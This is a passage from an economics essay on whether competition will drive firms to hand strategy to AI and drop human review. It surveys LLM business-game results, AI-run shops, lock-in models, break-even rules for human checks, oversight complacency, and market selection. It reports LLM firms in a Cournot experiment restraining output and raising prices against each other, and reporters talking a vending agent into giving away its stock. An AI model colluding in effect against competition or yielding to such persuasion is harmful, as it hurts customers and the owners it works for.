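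Allen and McDonald gave the game to 34 language models and compared their results with the first attempts of 249 MBA students. Four of the six models they questioned could already describe how to win the game, so Allen and McDonald changed every name in it and rewrote the briefing. After these changes, none of the six could give useful advice. Each run's score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year sales of the new technology.

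The early models did much worse than the students. Then o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, most of them released in early 2025, beat the students' average. The more advanced models that followed, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below it. They earned high profits from the old battery but neglected the new one. In one run GPT-5 paused all research into the new technology, citing long lead times. Switching off the rule about firing made little difference. When Allen and McDonald told the models to focus on the new technology, GPT-5 improved slightly, while o3-mini overspent on it and was fired sooner.

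The standard instructions did not tell the models what to maximise, so GPT-5 failed at a goal the researchers had picked. An owner who planned to sell the company in year eight might disagree with their scoring, although a buyer would also notice that the firm had no future product. The students also had an advantage because they were taking a course on this dilemma. Still, the newer models did worse at this game despite being better at answering hard science questions, so a firm can't assume that a model with higher general scores will be a better strategist. Allen and McDonald tested no models released after late 2025, and later ones may do better.

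### Competing against other models

The battery game has no live rivals. Economists often study rivalry with the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price depends on total output. Suppose two firms compete, the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. A firm that expects its rival to produce r units earns the most by producing (90 − r)/2. If both firms follow this rule, they settle at 30 units each, the price is 40, and each earns 900. This is the Nash equilibrium, where neither firm can earn more by changing only its own output.

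Both firms would earn more if they both produced less. At 22.5 units each, the price rises to 55 and each firm earns about 1,013. But either firm could then raise its own profit to about 1,139 by alone expanding to 33.75 units, so they normally don't keep output this low.

Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, put language models in charge of firms that chose how much to produce and how much to invest in cutting production costs. The models saw past output, prices and profits but not the formulas behind them. Against opponents that followed a fixed or mechanical rule, the models, especially GPT-4, made close to the best possible choices. Against each other, they produced less than the equilibrium amount, and the price sometimes reached twice the competitive level (the paper's abstract implies three times). Incompetence probably doesn't explain this, because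 their investment choices stayed close to the best available. When Deshpande and Jacobson forced the few largest firms to produce the most profitable amount given the other firms' output, prices fell back to the competitive level.

No people played, so the experiment doesn't compare AI with executives. It does raise a problem for the argument that competition forces firms to automate, which fails if automation weakens competition. If AI strategists compete less aggressively with each other, all the firms in the industry earn more, including any still run by people. A firm run by people could even expand while its automated rivals held back, at least until they responded.

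### Trials with real money

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the startup Andon Labs have let AI agents run small businesses. In Project Vend, an agent ran an automated shop in Anthropic's office. A similar machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom gave away a PlayStation and ordered a live fish, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. It went bankrupt after reporters persuaded it to give away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Similar agents can make a profit in simulations, where they don't face this kind of pressure from reporters.

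In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique managed by Luna, an agent that runs on Claude. The company took out a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, obtained the permits, gave Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the goods, set the prices, dealt with suppliers and hired the staff, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

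The results have been poor. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026) describes a shop with no price tags, four copies of a book about mushrooms and many candles. By late April, the shop had lost about $13,000. Luna calculated that it needed to make around $500 a day to cover its monthly costs, about half of them for rent. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The founders seem to have been right, since a reporter who visited in September found no customers and the shop losing money fast.

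Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Andon Labs presents the shop as a controlled experiment. However, nobody ran a matching shop with a human manager and the same lease. Many new boutiques lose money in their first months, so without that comparison the trial can't show that Luna, the shop's AI manager, is worse than an ordinary shopkeeper. It also offers no sign that Luna is better.

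People also made some of the shop's decisions, although one of the founders describes the company's shops and cafés as having no human "decision-makers" (Fortune, 2026). Andon Labs itself made the largest commitment, the lease. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August, Luna moved to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, after someone reminded it of an attendance policy it had written and then forgotten. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna only recommended the dismissal, and that people reviewed it and carried it out.

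In July 2026, Skyfall AI announced a more ambitious trial, in which it plans to buy a company and put an AI in charge. An established business would have a record under human managers to compare with, but nobody could tell from a single company whether a good year came from the AI or from the market.

### Could automated strategy get stuck?

Even an AI strategist that forecasts very well could leave a firm stuck with a second-rate strategy. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, from the same *Strategy Science* issue, argues this with a mathematical model of an industry in which every firm lets software choose its business model. The software has a catalogue of possible business models, perhaps trillions of them. It predicts what each would earn over the next few years, picks the one with the highest forecast, and corrects its forecasts after observing the result, so it learns only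 about the options it tries.

The paper illustrates this with two firms in the same Cournot market as above. Each can produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units, and its software starts with rough estimates that these would earn 837, 778 and 534. Both firms choose 22.5. The resulting price is high, so the choice looks good and they repeat it. Either firm could have earned 1,125 by producing 30 while its rival stayed at 22.5, but its software never tries that option because the estimate for it remains at 778. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each firm correctly forecasts the results of its own choices but may be wrong about the alternatives it doesn't try.

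The paper proves that under its assumptions an industry always ends up close to such a state, often long before the firms have worked through their catalogues. They may still launch new products every year. What stops is the adoption of new business models. A person can restart the process by adding a business model that the catalogue lacked, but managers may not want to. In the model, they look for a new one only if

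ηδᵈ(2ω − 1)s / (1 − δ) > K + φ + η(1 − δᵈ)V.

Here V is the value of carrying on as before, K is the cost of the search, and η is the chance that the search succeeds. Success cuts costs by s a year, but only after the software has spent d years relearning the market. The discount factor δ is what next year's money is worth today. The expected cost of retaliation and disruption is φ, and ω is the chance that the industry then returns to comfortable profits instead of falling into a price war. A price war would leave the firm worse off by as much as it had hoped to gain.

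If a firm earns 10 a year and δ is 0.9, V is 100. If the search has an even chance of finding a saving of 2 a year, relearning takes two years, and ω is 0.8, the left side is about 4.9. The last term on the right is 9.5, so the managers would keep things as they are even if the search were free and no rival retaliated.

That result depends on the harsh assumption that a firm earns nothing while its software relearns. If the firm kept 90% of its income during those two years, the last term would fall from 9.5 to about 1, and a cheap search would pay for itself. The model also assumes that only people can notice that something is missing from the catalogue. The paper acknowledges that this is its most controversial assumption and leaves open whether future systems will be able to do this too. It also points out that companies run entirely by people fall into similar traps.

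No industry has automated its strategy, so nobody has observed this kind of lock-in. The battery game is a partial parallel because the newer models also stayed with the established business, but they did so from the start, without years of feedback reinforcing that choice.

If the model is right, fully automated firms could be very profitable and still be vulnerable to a newcomer whose business model is outside the options their software evaluates. Competition would then favour firms that kept people to question those options, provided that those people had the authority and incentive to change them.

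### What if rivals use the same model?

A firm gains little from excellent advice if its competitors get the same advice. In the Kickstarter tournament, all versions of GPT-5 except the smallest produced very similar rankings, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.97. Three companies that used these models to choose acquisitions would often want to buy the same target.

Suppose an acquisition target is worth 100 to any buyer and its owner would accept 60. If only one firm's software identifies the opportunity, that firm can gain 40. If two firms' software does, they bid against each other until the price is close to 100, and the seller takes nearly all of the gain. A third firm without the software still does worse than either of them, because it tends to win only the auctions that better-informed bidders have abandoned, and so overpays. Shared models can therefore eliminate the gain from using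 AI while still leaving firms without it at a disadvantage.

This gives every firm a reason to buy the forecast, but not, by itself, a reason to remove its human check. The need for speed might provide one. If two firms learn of the same bargain at the same time, the one that can sign without first convening its directors may get it. Large acquisitions rarely work this way, because buyers need time to examine the accounts and arrange finance, but smaller and more frequent deals could.

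Firms that use the same software may still end up with different strategies. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* points out that firms usually have good reason to avoid copying each other, so the same program could direct each to a different profitable niche. Firms also have different factories, staff and private data. Csaszar and colleagues expect that if everyone has good forecasts, the advantage will shift to firms that have better information to feed into them, ask better questions and are better able to act on the answers.

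Shared mistakes may be a bigger danger than shared insight. If every battery maker in Allen and McDonald's game had relied on the leading models of mid-2025, the whole industry would have neglected the new technology. Market selection can't correct an error that every firm makes, at least until an outsider enters the market.

### Framing the options and winning commitment

In nearly all of these tests, AI evaluates options that someone else has defined. The Kickstarter forecasters compared two summaries at a time, players in the battery game chose 14 numbers a year, and those in the Cournot market chose two. An executive usually has to work out what the options are first. For example, the editor of a newspaper that is losing readers might have to come up with the ideas of cutting its price, starting a podcast, merging with a rival or becoming a charity before comparing them.

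The evidence on framing is thinner and mixed. Allen and McDonald describe a study in which judges rated AI's business ideas above people's, but no market tested the ideas. They also describe an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On a case that required making sense of messy company data, consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right recommendation, yet their write-ups got higher marks. GPT-4 is an old model now, but a well-written bad recommendation is a serious problem for any board that judges a plan by reading it.

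Andon Market is the only one of these trials in which an AI had to decide what kind of business to run, within the limits of its lease, and it chose to sell candles. One shop is very little evidence, but the choice fits the view in *Can AI Do Strategy?* that forming a new idea of how a business could work is the hardest part of strategy to automate. The essay's examples are Sam Walton planning Walmart's network of stores and Steve Jobs designing the Macintosh. A firm has little data for judging such an idea in advance, because most of the data comes from trying it.

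Strategy also depends on other people's commitment, which the tests barely measure. Kickstarter's backers decided how much each project raised, and the forecasters could not influence them. Csaszar and colleagues note that the result of an acquisition, by contrast, depends partly on how well the buyer combines the two companies. An executive who has picked the best target still has to persuade lenders to finance the purchase, keep the target's engineers from leaving, and get two formerly competing sales teams to share customers.

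## When a human check is worth its cost

Even if software makes better decisions than executives on average, a firm may profit from keeping a person who can stop the software's worst ones. It profits if the losses that person prevents exceed the cost of the review.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a company's software proposes acquisitions and a director reviews each one. Let p be the chance that a proposal contains a serious error, q the chance that the director catches it, and L the loss that the company then avoids. The director will also turn down some good proposals. Let f be the chance of that happening to any good proposal, and G the gain the company then misses. The director's time costs w, and the delay costs D. The check is worth keeping if

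p × q × L > (1 − p) × f × G + w + D.

Suppose a director reviews each proposal before the firm acts on it. The director catches half of all serious errors, each of which would lose the firm $50 million, but wrongly rejects 5% of good proposals, each of which would gain it $5 million. The director's time and the delay each cost $50,000 per proposal. If 2% of proposals contain a serious error, the check saves an average of $500,000 per proposal and costs $345,000, so it is worthwhile. If only 1% do, it saves $250,000 and costs about $348,000, so the check loses money. The break-even error rate is about 1.4%.

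Most of that cost comes from good deals that the director rejects. Even a free and instant review would lose money in this example if fewer than about 1% of proposals contained serious errors. A more accurate director would help much more than a cheaper one. Cutting wrongful rejections from 5% to 1% would lower the break-even error rate from 1.4% to 0.6%. Deal size matters less, since making both the possible loss and gain ten times as large would lower the break-even rate only to about 1.0%. Human checks are easiest to justify where a mistake costs far more than a good decision earns.

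Competition affects the rule mainly through D, the cost of delay. A D of $50,000 could represent a 1% chance that a rival buys the $5 million bargain during the review. If faster rivals raised that chance to 10%, D would be $500,000, and the check would pay only if more than about 3.2% of proposals contained serious errors. A well-run firm might then drop a check it would have kept in a slower industry.

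*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. It measures the reviewer's quality by the chance that a figure is wrong after review, whether the reviewer missed an error or introduced one. Review is worthwhile only if the software's error rate exceeds this chance by more than the cost of review divided by the loss from an error. If 2% of figures are wrong after review and the software alone gets 1% wrong, review isn't worthwhile even if it's free.

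### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Managers sometimes override software because they have information it lacks, and sometimes because they are biased or mistaken. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, tried to find out which was more common at 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs. The firms had introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but recruiters could still hire whomever they liked. After the firms introduced the test, new workers stayed about 25% longer. This was an important gain because the typical recruit left after 99 days and spent several weeks of that time in paid training.

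Recruiters made an exception when they hired an applicant over someone with a higher rating. They made about 22% of the exceptions they could have made, and some made far more than others. Recruits stayed 6 to 7% less time for each standard deviation their recruiter's exception rate was above average. Some of the passed-over applicants were hired later, which allowed a more direct comparison. Those rated green stayed about 14% longer than the red-rated applicants hired ahead of them. Hoffman and colleagues also found no sign that workers hired as exceptions were more productive while they stayed.

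Recruiters chose how often to make exceptions, so other differences between them could explain part of the result. The researchers also couldn't see job offers, so a recruiter whose green applicants all declined would look like one who had ignored the test. However, the pattern also held where there were at least as many green applicants as jobs.

The result is evidence against letting people override routine decisions, but it is weak evidence about strategic ones. These recruiters rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues cite research on more skilled work in which human judgement did help. For example, expert reviews of scientific proposals contained information missing from the applicants' CVs. A director reviewing an acquisition is probably more like those experts than the recruiters, but may still be swayed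 by pet projects and grudges.

### People and AI deciding together

Laboratory experiments allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can measure people alone, AI alone and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 such experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.23). Here g is Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores.

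Combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI classified 73% of bird pictures correctly and people 81%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73% but people only 55%, and together they managed 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust the machine. The best model in the Kickstarter tournament ranked ventures better than any of the human participants, and in such cases adding a person has tended to make the results worse.

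Those experiments mostly used AI that is now obsolete, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. The loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same three researchers in which AI agents collected results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. That comparison also sets a demanding standard, since a firm has to choose between people and software before it knows which will do better.

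These averages usually count every mistake equally, but in the acquisition example a bad purchase costs ten times as much as a missed bargain. A reviewer who lowers overall accuracy can therefore still be worth having. To apply the break-even rule, a firm needs separate estimates of how often reviewers catch errors and how often they spoil good decisions.

An experiment by Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, provides the data to calculate both. They recruited 416 people online to answer 3,957 questions of the kind that come up in supervising AI, such as whether a plan is unsafe or a statement is a lie. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's. The groups were right on about 37% of the questions that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong, and wrong on about 24% of those it got right. When people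 first saw three candidate answers from the model, these figures fell to about 21% and 16%.

If directors in the acquisition example judged proposals as accurately as people in the study did unaided, review would be worth its cost once 6.6% of proposals contained serious errors. With the accuracy of people who saw the model's suggestions, the threshold rises to 8.3%. The suggestions made people more likely to agree with the model when it was right, but worse at catching its mistakes. Neither threshold is a forecast for a real board, because directors should know more about acquisitions than online workers know about AI safety, and the researchers chose questions that are hard for models. Results also varied a great deal by task. In one set of questions, people working unaided recognised about 90% of the unsafe plans.

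A firm could save money by sending reviewers only the decisions its software is unsure about. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found that this was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than AI alone. The AI was about as confident when wrong as when right, and people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions. Dividing the work looks more promising. In the updated analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies differed in other ways too. For an acquisition, the software might value the target while a director who knows the industry finds out whether its best engineers plan to leave.

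### How a check becomes nominal

The software's error rate and the reviewer's skill affect each other, though the rule treats them as separate numbers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy at reading mammograms fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong suggestions. Experienced radiologists were misled less than novices but still did badly. In another experiment, recruiters with better AI read applications less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

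Suppose a firm's software improves, and the share of its proposals with serious errors falls from 4% to 2%. An alert director who still catches half of those errors is worth paying for, but one who has relaxed and catches only 20% saves the firm $200,000 per proposal and costs it $345,000. The firm might then abolish the check because it is no longer worth its cost, when it could have made the check effective again.

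Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, make the same point about AI agents after watching scientists test them in a computational biology laboratory. A highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent and failures are harder to notice. They argue that a supervisor needs to understand what the system can do, see what it is doing, have real control over it, and have time to step in before the damage is done. Someone who lacks these becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

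Firms can encourage more careful review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that people check AI output more carefully when checking takes less effort or when they are more aware of the consequences of an error. But it also notes that a firm's capacity to review doesn't grow just because its software produces more. *Queue & AI* (2026) models review as a queue in which each minute spent on one case makes all the others wait. In the simplest queueing model, a review that takes a day of work takes two days to come back if the reviewer is busy half the time, and ten days if they are busy 90% of the time. D can therefore rise steeply as software makes more proposals, even if no rival has become faster.

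Reviewing only some decisions is the obvious response, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model of how many to leave alone. If a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of a review, h the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β the extent to which unreviewed errors feed into later ones, the average cost per action is

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

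With h at 30% of c and β at 1.5, the cheapest policy reviews 22% of actions and costs 0.73c per action. Reviewing nothing costs 0.75c, so a manager might reasonably skip review. If β doubles to 3, reviewing nothing costs 1.2c, which is more than reviewing everything, and the best policy is to review about 61% of actions. The model is conceptual, and nobody has measured β for a real firm. Still, it explains why a firm could find each individual review too expensive and still lose money by abolishing review altogether.

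Reviewers may also get worse over time. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people stay competent to supervise a task by practising it, and that AI now does the work that gave them this practice. If a company's directors have not valued a business themselves in ten years, q may have fallen without anyone deciding to lower it.

### When nobody can act in time

In some markets, any delay forfeits the whole gain. Funds that track the S&P 500 trade in the New York area, and futures on the same index trade in Chicago. Their prices should move together because they follow the same index, but for a few thousandths of a second after one moves, the other is out of date, and a fast trader can profit from the stale price. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, 2015) found that competition shortened the typical gap from 97 milliseconds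 in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit available from each gap hardly changed. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between the two areas, which saved roughly 3 milliseconds on a round trip.

Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill later observed the races directly, in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). They used London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade, so they could see the losers as well as the winners. Races happened about once a minute in each of the largest stocks and made up about a fifth of all trading. They most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, which is at least 20,000 times as long.

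No firm could profitably have a person approve each of these trades, because it would lose every race. Competition has removed people from this kind of decision. But each trade is a small operational decision, with the average race worth only about half the smallest possible price change, and people can still set the strategy.

The reward for speed also depends on market rules. Exchanges usually process orders one at a time, in order of arrival. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then fills them at a single price. Orders in the same batch compete on price, so arriving a few millionths of a second before a rival gives almost no advantage. A tenth of a second is still too short for a human trader, so this rule wouldn't bring people back, but a longer interval can. In the United States, a public offer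 to buy a company's shares from its shareholders must stay open for at least 20 business days, which gives rival bidders' boards time to meet.

### Knight Capital

The American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent orders to stock exchanges, but a technician missed one server and nobody checked the work. That server still held Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

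Power Peg split a large order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once the large order was filled. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that counted the shares to another part of its system, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. So when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, Power Peg kept trading after filling them. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks before Knight stopped it.

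A human check before the launch would probably have prevented the loss. The SEC found that double-checking the installation could have revealed the missed server. If the check cost $1,000, it would pay for itself even if it prevented a loss of this size only once in 460,000 installations.

Once trading began, people were much less useful. Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but it hadn't marked them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff could see a huge position building up, but their monitoring screen didn't show the firm's limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which set off Power Peg on those as well. By then Knight was losing about $10 million a minute. An automatic cap on the firm's total exposure, of the kind the US market access rule already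 required, could have stopped the orders before anyone understood the fault.

### Zillow

The property website Zillow lost a similar amount much more slowly. It began buying homes in 2018, using software to estimate what each would sell for some months later, after light repairs. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold about 3,000. Price growth was slowing, and Zillow found that it had paid more for many homes than it could expect to sell them for. It wrote down their value by $304 million, warned of further losses, and in November closed the business and announced it would cut about a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices were far harder to forecast than the company had expected.

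Zillow employed pricing specialists to check prices. According to press reports at the time, it raised its offers and told the specialists to stop questioning the algorithm because it was trying to catch up with its larger rival Opendoor. If those reports are right, competition led Zillow to weaken a human check, and its business suffered for it within months.

It is less clear that the specialists would have saved it. A second valuation of a house is cheap compared with the possible loss. If it costs $500 and an overpayment costs $30,000, it breaks even by preventing one overpayment for every 60 houses checked, leaving aside any good purchases it blocks. But a valuer who relies on recent sales of similar homes will make the same mistake as the software when the whole market turns. Opendoor stayed in the business and lost more than $900 million in a single quarter of 2022.

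Executives themselves made the more important decision, which was to buy thousands of homes a month based on such uncertain forecasts, and they could have reversed it at any time. A board that asked what would happen if every forecast were 5% too high might have prevented more of the loss than any number of valuers.

### Does badly supervised AI make business sense?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect losses like these to keep people in control. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they predict that market forces will drive firms to supervise AI, because poorly controlled AI "will be too error prone to make business sense". They don't recommend that a person approve every decision, because they think this would usually sacrifice so much of the benefit of automation that the reviewer would start approving decisions without checking them or the firm would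 lose out to a less safe competitor.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer audits, monitoring that calls in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, strict limits on what the system can access, and circuit breakers that shut it down automatically. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* says that controlling AI this way "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Knight Capital's losses support the case for circuit breakers. These methods suit frequent operational decisions better than acquisitions, but acquisitions are rare enough for people to approve each one.

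Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as the most cautious of four leading developers, became the leader in safety, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise was due to close. But they also say Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence, so regulators deserve part of the credit. They give social media as a counterexample, where it is hard to trace a harm to a particular recommendation algorithm and the companies arguably spent too little on safety.

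When harm is hard to trace, a firm may bear only part of the loss, which gives it less reason to keep its checks, as in the two-firm game. In the acquisition example, if the firm would bear a third of the $50 million loss, the error rate at which the check pays for itself rises from 1.4% to about 4.1%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim also gets weaker as AI improves, even for a firm that bears the whole loss. It depends on AI being "too error prone", and the error rate p can fall. In the original example, a firm whose software improved from a 2% error rate to 1% would earn more by dropping the check. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, and to become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about its limits no longer matter. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would have this effect,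 but they accept that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin improving itself.

A human check can remain worthwhile as software improves, because firms tend to trust better software with higher-stakes decisions. If the chance of a serious error halves while the possible loss doubles, the check saves as much as before. A firm also has to know that the error rate is low. After n decisions without a serious error, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below the 1.4% break-even point, it would need about 215 decisions in a row without a serious error, made in conditions like those it will face in future. A record of 20 good acquisitions in a row is still consistent with a serious error in one deal out of eight, though a board may feel sure of the software after seeing it.

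## Whether markets eliminate firms that decide less well

A firm earns less than it could if it keeps a human check that no longer pays for itself. The argument from competition also requires that automated rivals outgrow the firm or force it to copy them. Economists have argued since 1950 about how reliably markets remove firms that make worse decisions. Most of their evidence suggests that markets do remove these firms, but slowly.

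### The case for market selection

Economic models usually assume that firms maximise profit, although few managers know enough about their costs and customers to do so. Alchian (1950) argues in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that economists can predict a great deal without assuming that managers know these things. In his example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. Someone who knew where the petrol was could have predicted this without assuming that any driver had planned the route. Similarly, firms that happen to use profitable methods stay in business, and the others run out of money.

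In 1953 Milton Friedman went further, arguing that a firm whose behaviour comes close to maximising profit will prosper and expand, while any other firm will tend to lose resources and will survive only if someone outside keeps supplying more. He concluded that economists can treat the surviving firms as if they had maximised profit. The argument from competition depends on something like Friedman's version, in which firms that don't use the most profitable way of making decisions eventually disappear.

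Alchian's own claim was weaker. He wrote that "realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability". A firm has to outperform its actual competitors, not an ideal firm. A company with a slow board can do well among other companies with slow boards. If a faster competitor arrives, the company will earn less, but it will have to close only if it can no longer cover its costs.

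Alchian also warned against treating survival as proof of skill. He borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would remain after a thousand years. Similarly, if thousands of firms automate their strategy, a few will do very well for years by luck alone.

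### Early objections

Edith Penrose replied in 1952 that the comparison with biology leaves out human purposes. Animals compete because they produce more offspring than their surroundings can feed, whereas firms compete because people want to make money. The theory therefore depends on some of the profit-seeking it was supposed to do without. People can also change the conditions they compete under. A company losing to automated rivals can advertise its human managers, buy one of the rivals, or lobby for a law that requires human approval.

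Market selection can favour a way of deciding only if the firms that use it keep using it. Sidney Winter, later working with Richard Nelson, therefore asked what a firm carries over from year to year, and the two treated a firm's routines as the counterpart of genes. In their simplest model, where prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology, profit maximisers have the most money to reinvest, so they grow fastest and take over the market. In a real market, prices change as successful firms expand, so a routine that outperformed others at the old prices may no longer do so.

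In markets with only a few firms, a company can also get ahead by hurting its rivals. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, calls this "spiteful" behaviour. In the Cournot market described earlier, two firms each produce 30 units and earn 900. If one raises its output to 36 and the other stays at 30, the price falls from 40 to 34, and the first firm earns 864 while the second earns 720. The first firm loses 36 in profit but costs its rival 180, so if lenders support whichever firm earns more, the first is more likely to survive. Either an automated firm or one run by people could win this way without making better decisions than its rival.

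### A theorem about survivors

Friedman's conclusion can fail even when no firm has any power over prices. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a firm that maximises profit is sure to go bankrupt eventually, while some firms that don't maximise profit may last forever.

In this model, a firm's earnings vary at random around an average. The firm can choose safer or riskier ways of operating, but all carry some risk. It can keep its earnings as capital or pay them out, and it fails for good when its capital runs out. Returns to capital are decreasing, which means an extra dollar of capital adds less to average earnings than it could earn in interest elsewhere. Profit means the expected value today of everything the firm will ever pay out.

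A dollar kept in the firm protects it against ruin, but the owners have to do without that dollar. Once the firm's reserves reach a certain level, a little more protection is worth less than a dollar, so a profit maximiser pays out everything above that level. Its reserves therefore never grow beyond a fixed ceiling. From there, a long enough run of losses will bankrupt it, and given unlimited time such a run is practically certain to come. A more cautious firm pays out less than it earns and lets its reserves grow, so that the danger recedes. If it earns m a year on average with variance s, pays out w a year, and starts with reserves of y, its chance of never failing is

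1 − e^(−2(m − w)y/s)

as long as m is greater than w.

Suppose a firm earns $10 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $20 million, and the interest rate is 5%. A profit maximiser would let its reserves grow to about $84 million, at which point the firm would be worth $200 million to its owners. A cautious firm that had the same reserves and paid out $8 million a year would be worth only about $134 million, but it would have a 57% chance of lasting forever, whereas the profit maximiser would be certain to fail eventually.

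Dutta and Radner show that investors will fund even the cautious firm if the best firms could return more than the capital market demands, because some of those firms can then give up part of the return and still attract investors. In the example, investors who put in $84 million can expect payouts worth $134 million, which many would accept. If enough different kinds of firm get started, after a long time nearly all the survivors will be firms that didn't maximise profit, even if new firms keep entering.

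However, the profit maximiser in the example would last about 120 years on average after reaching its ceiling, or about 600 if its earnings were half as variable. The theorem refutes the claim that only profit maximisers can survive, but it is little help in predicting which firms will still exist in 2050.

It also concerns how much a firm pays out more than how well it decides. But if bad decisions lowered the cautious firm's average earnings from $10 million to $8.5 million, its chance of lasting forever would fall from 57% to 19%. A human check could improve the firm's chances even if the check lost money on average. If review cost $0.5 million a year but halved the variance of the firm's earnings by stopping the worst decisions, its chance of lasting forever would rise from 57% to 72%. Markets in which firms can be ruined may therefore favour checks that fail the break-even rule in the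 previous section, because that rule includes only average gains and losses.

The result depends on how firms fail. Dutta and Radner acknowledge that takeovers might change it, since a buyer could acquire the cautious firm and pay out its spare reserves. Using a different model, Blume and Easley (2002) found in *Optimality and natural selection in markets* that selection does favour profit maximisers, but that in the long run the market still doesn't behave as it would if every firm maximised profit.

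### How long it takes to outgrow a rival

Even if selection favours automated firms, they need time to take over a market. Suppose their sales grow faster than those of human-run firms by a constant amount g a year. After t years, the ratio of the automated share of the market to the human-run share has been multiplied by

e^(gt).

To get from 1% of the market to half of it, automated firms have to raise this ratio from 1/99 to 1, which takes (ln 99)/g years, or about 4.6/g.

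| Growth gap per year | Years from 1% to half the market | Years from 1% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 460 | 679 |
| 3 points | 153 | 226 |
| 10 points | 46 | 68 |
| 30 points | 15 | 23 |

Higher profits may produce only a small gap in growth. If automated firms earn 12% a year on their capital, human-run firms earn 10%, and both reinvest half of it, the automated firms grow one percentage point faster. Outside investors can widen the gap much further by giving a promising automated start-up the money to double in size every year. But a gap that wide is harder to sustain once automated firms are large. If they already have half the market in an industry of constant size, a 30-point gap requires them to find the customers, premises and equipment to grow by 15% a year while human-run firms shrink by 15%.

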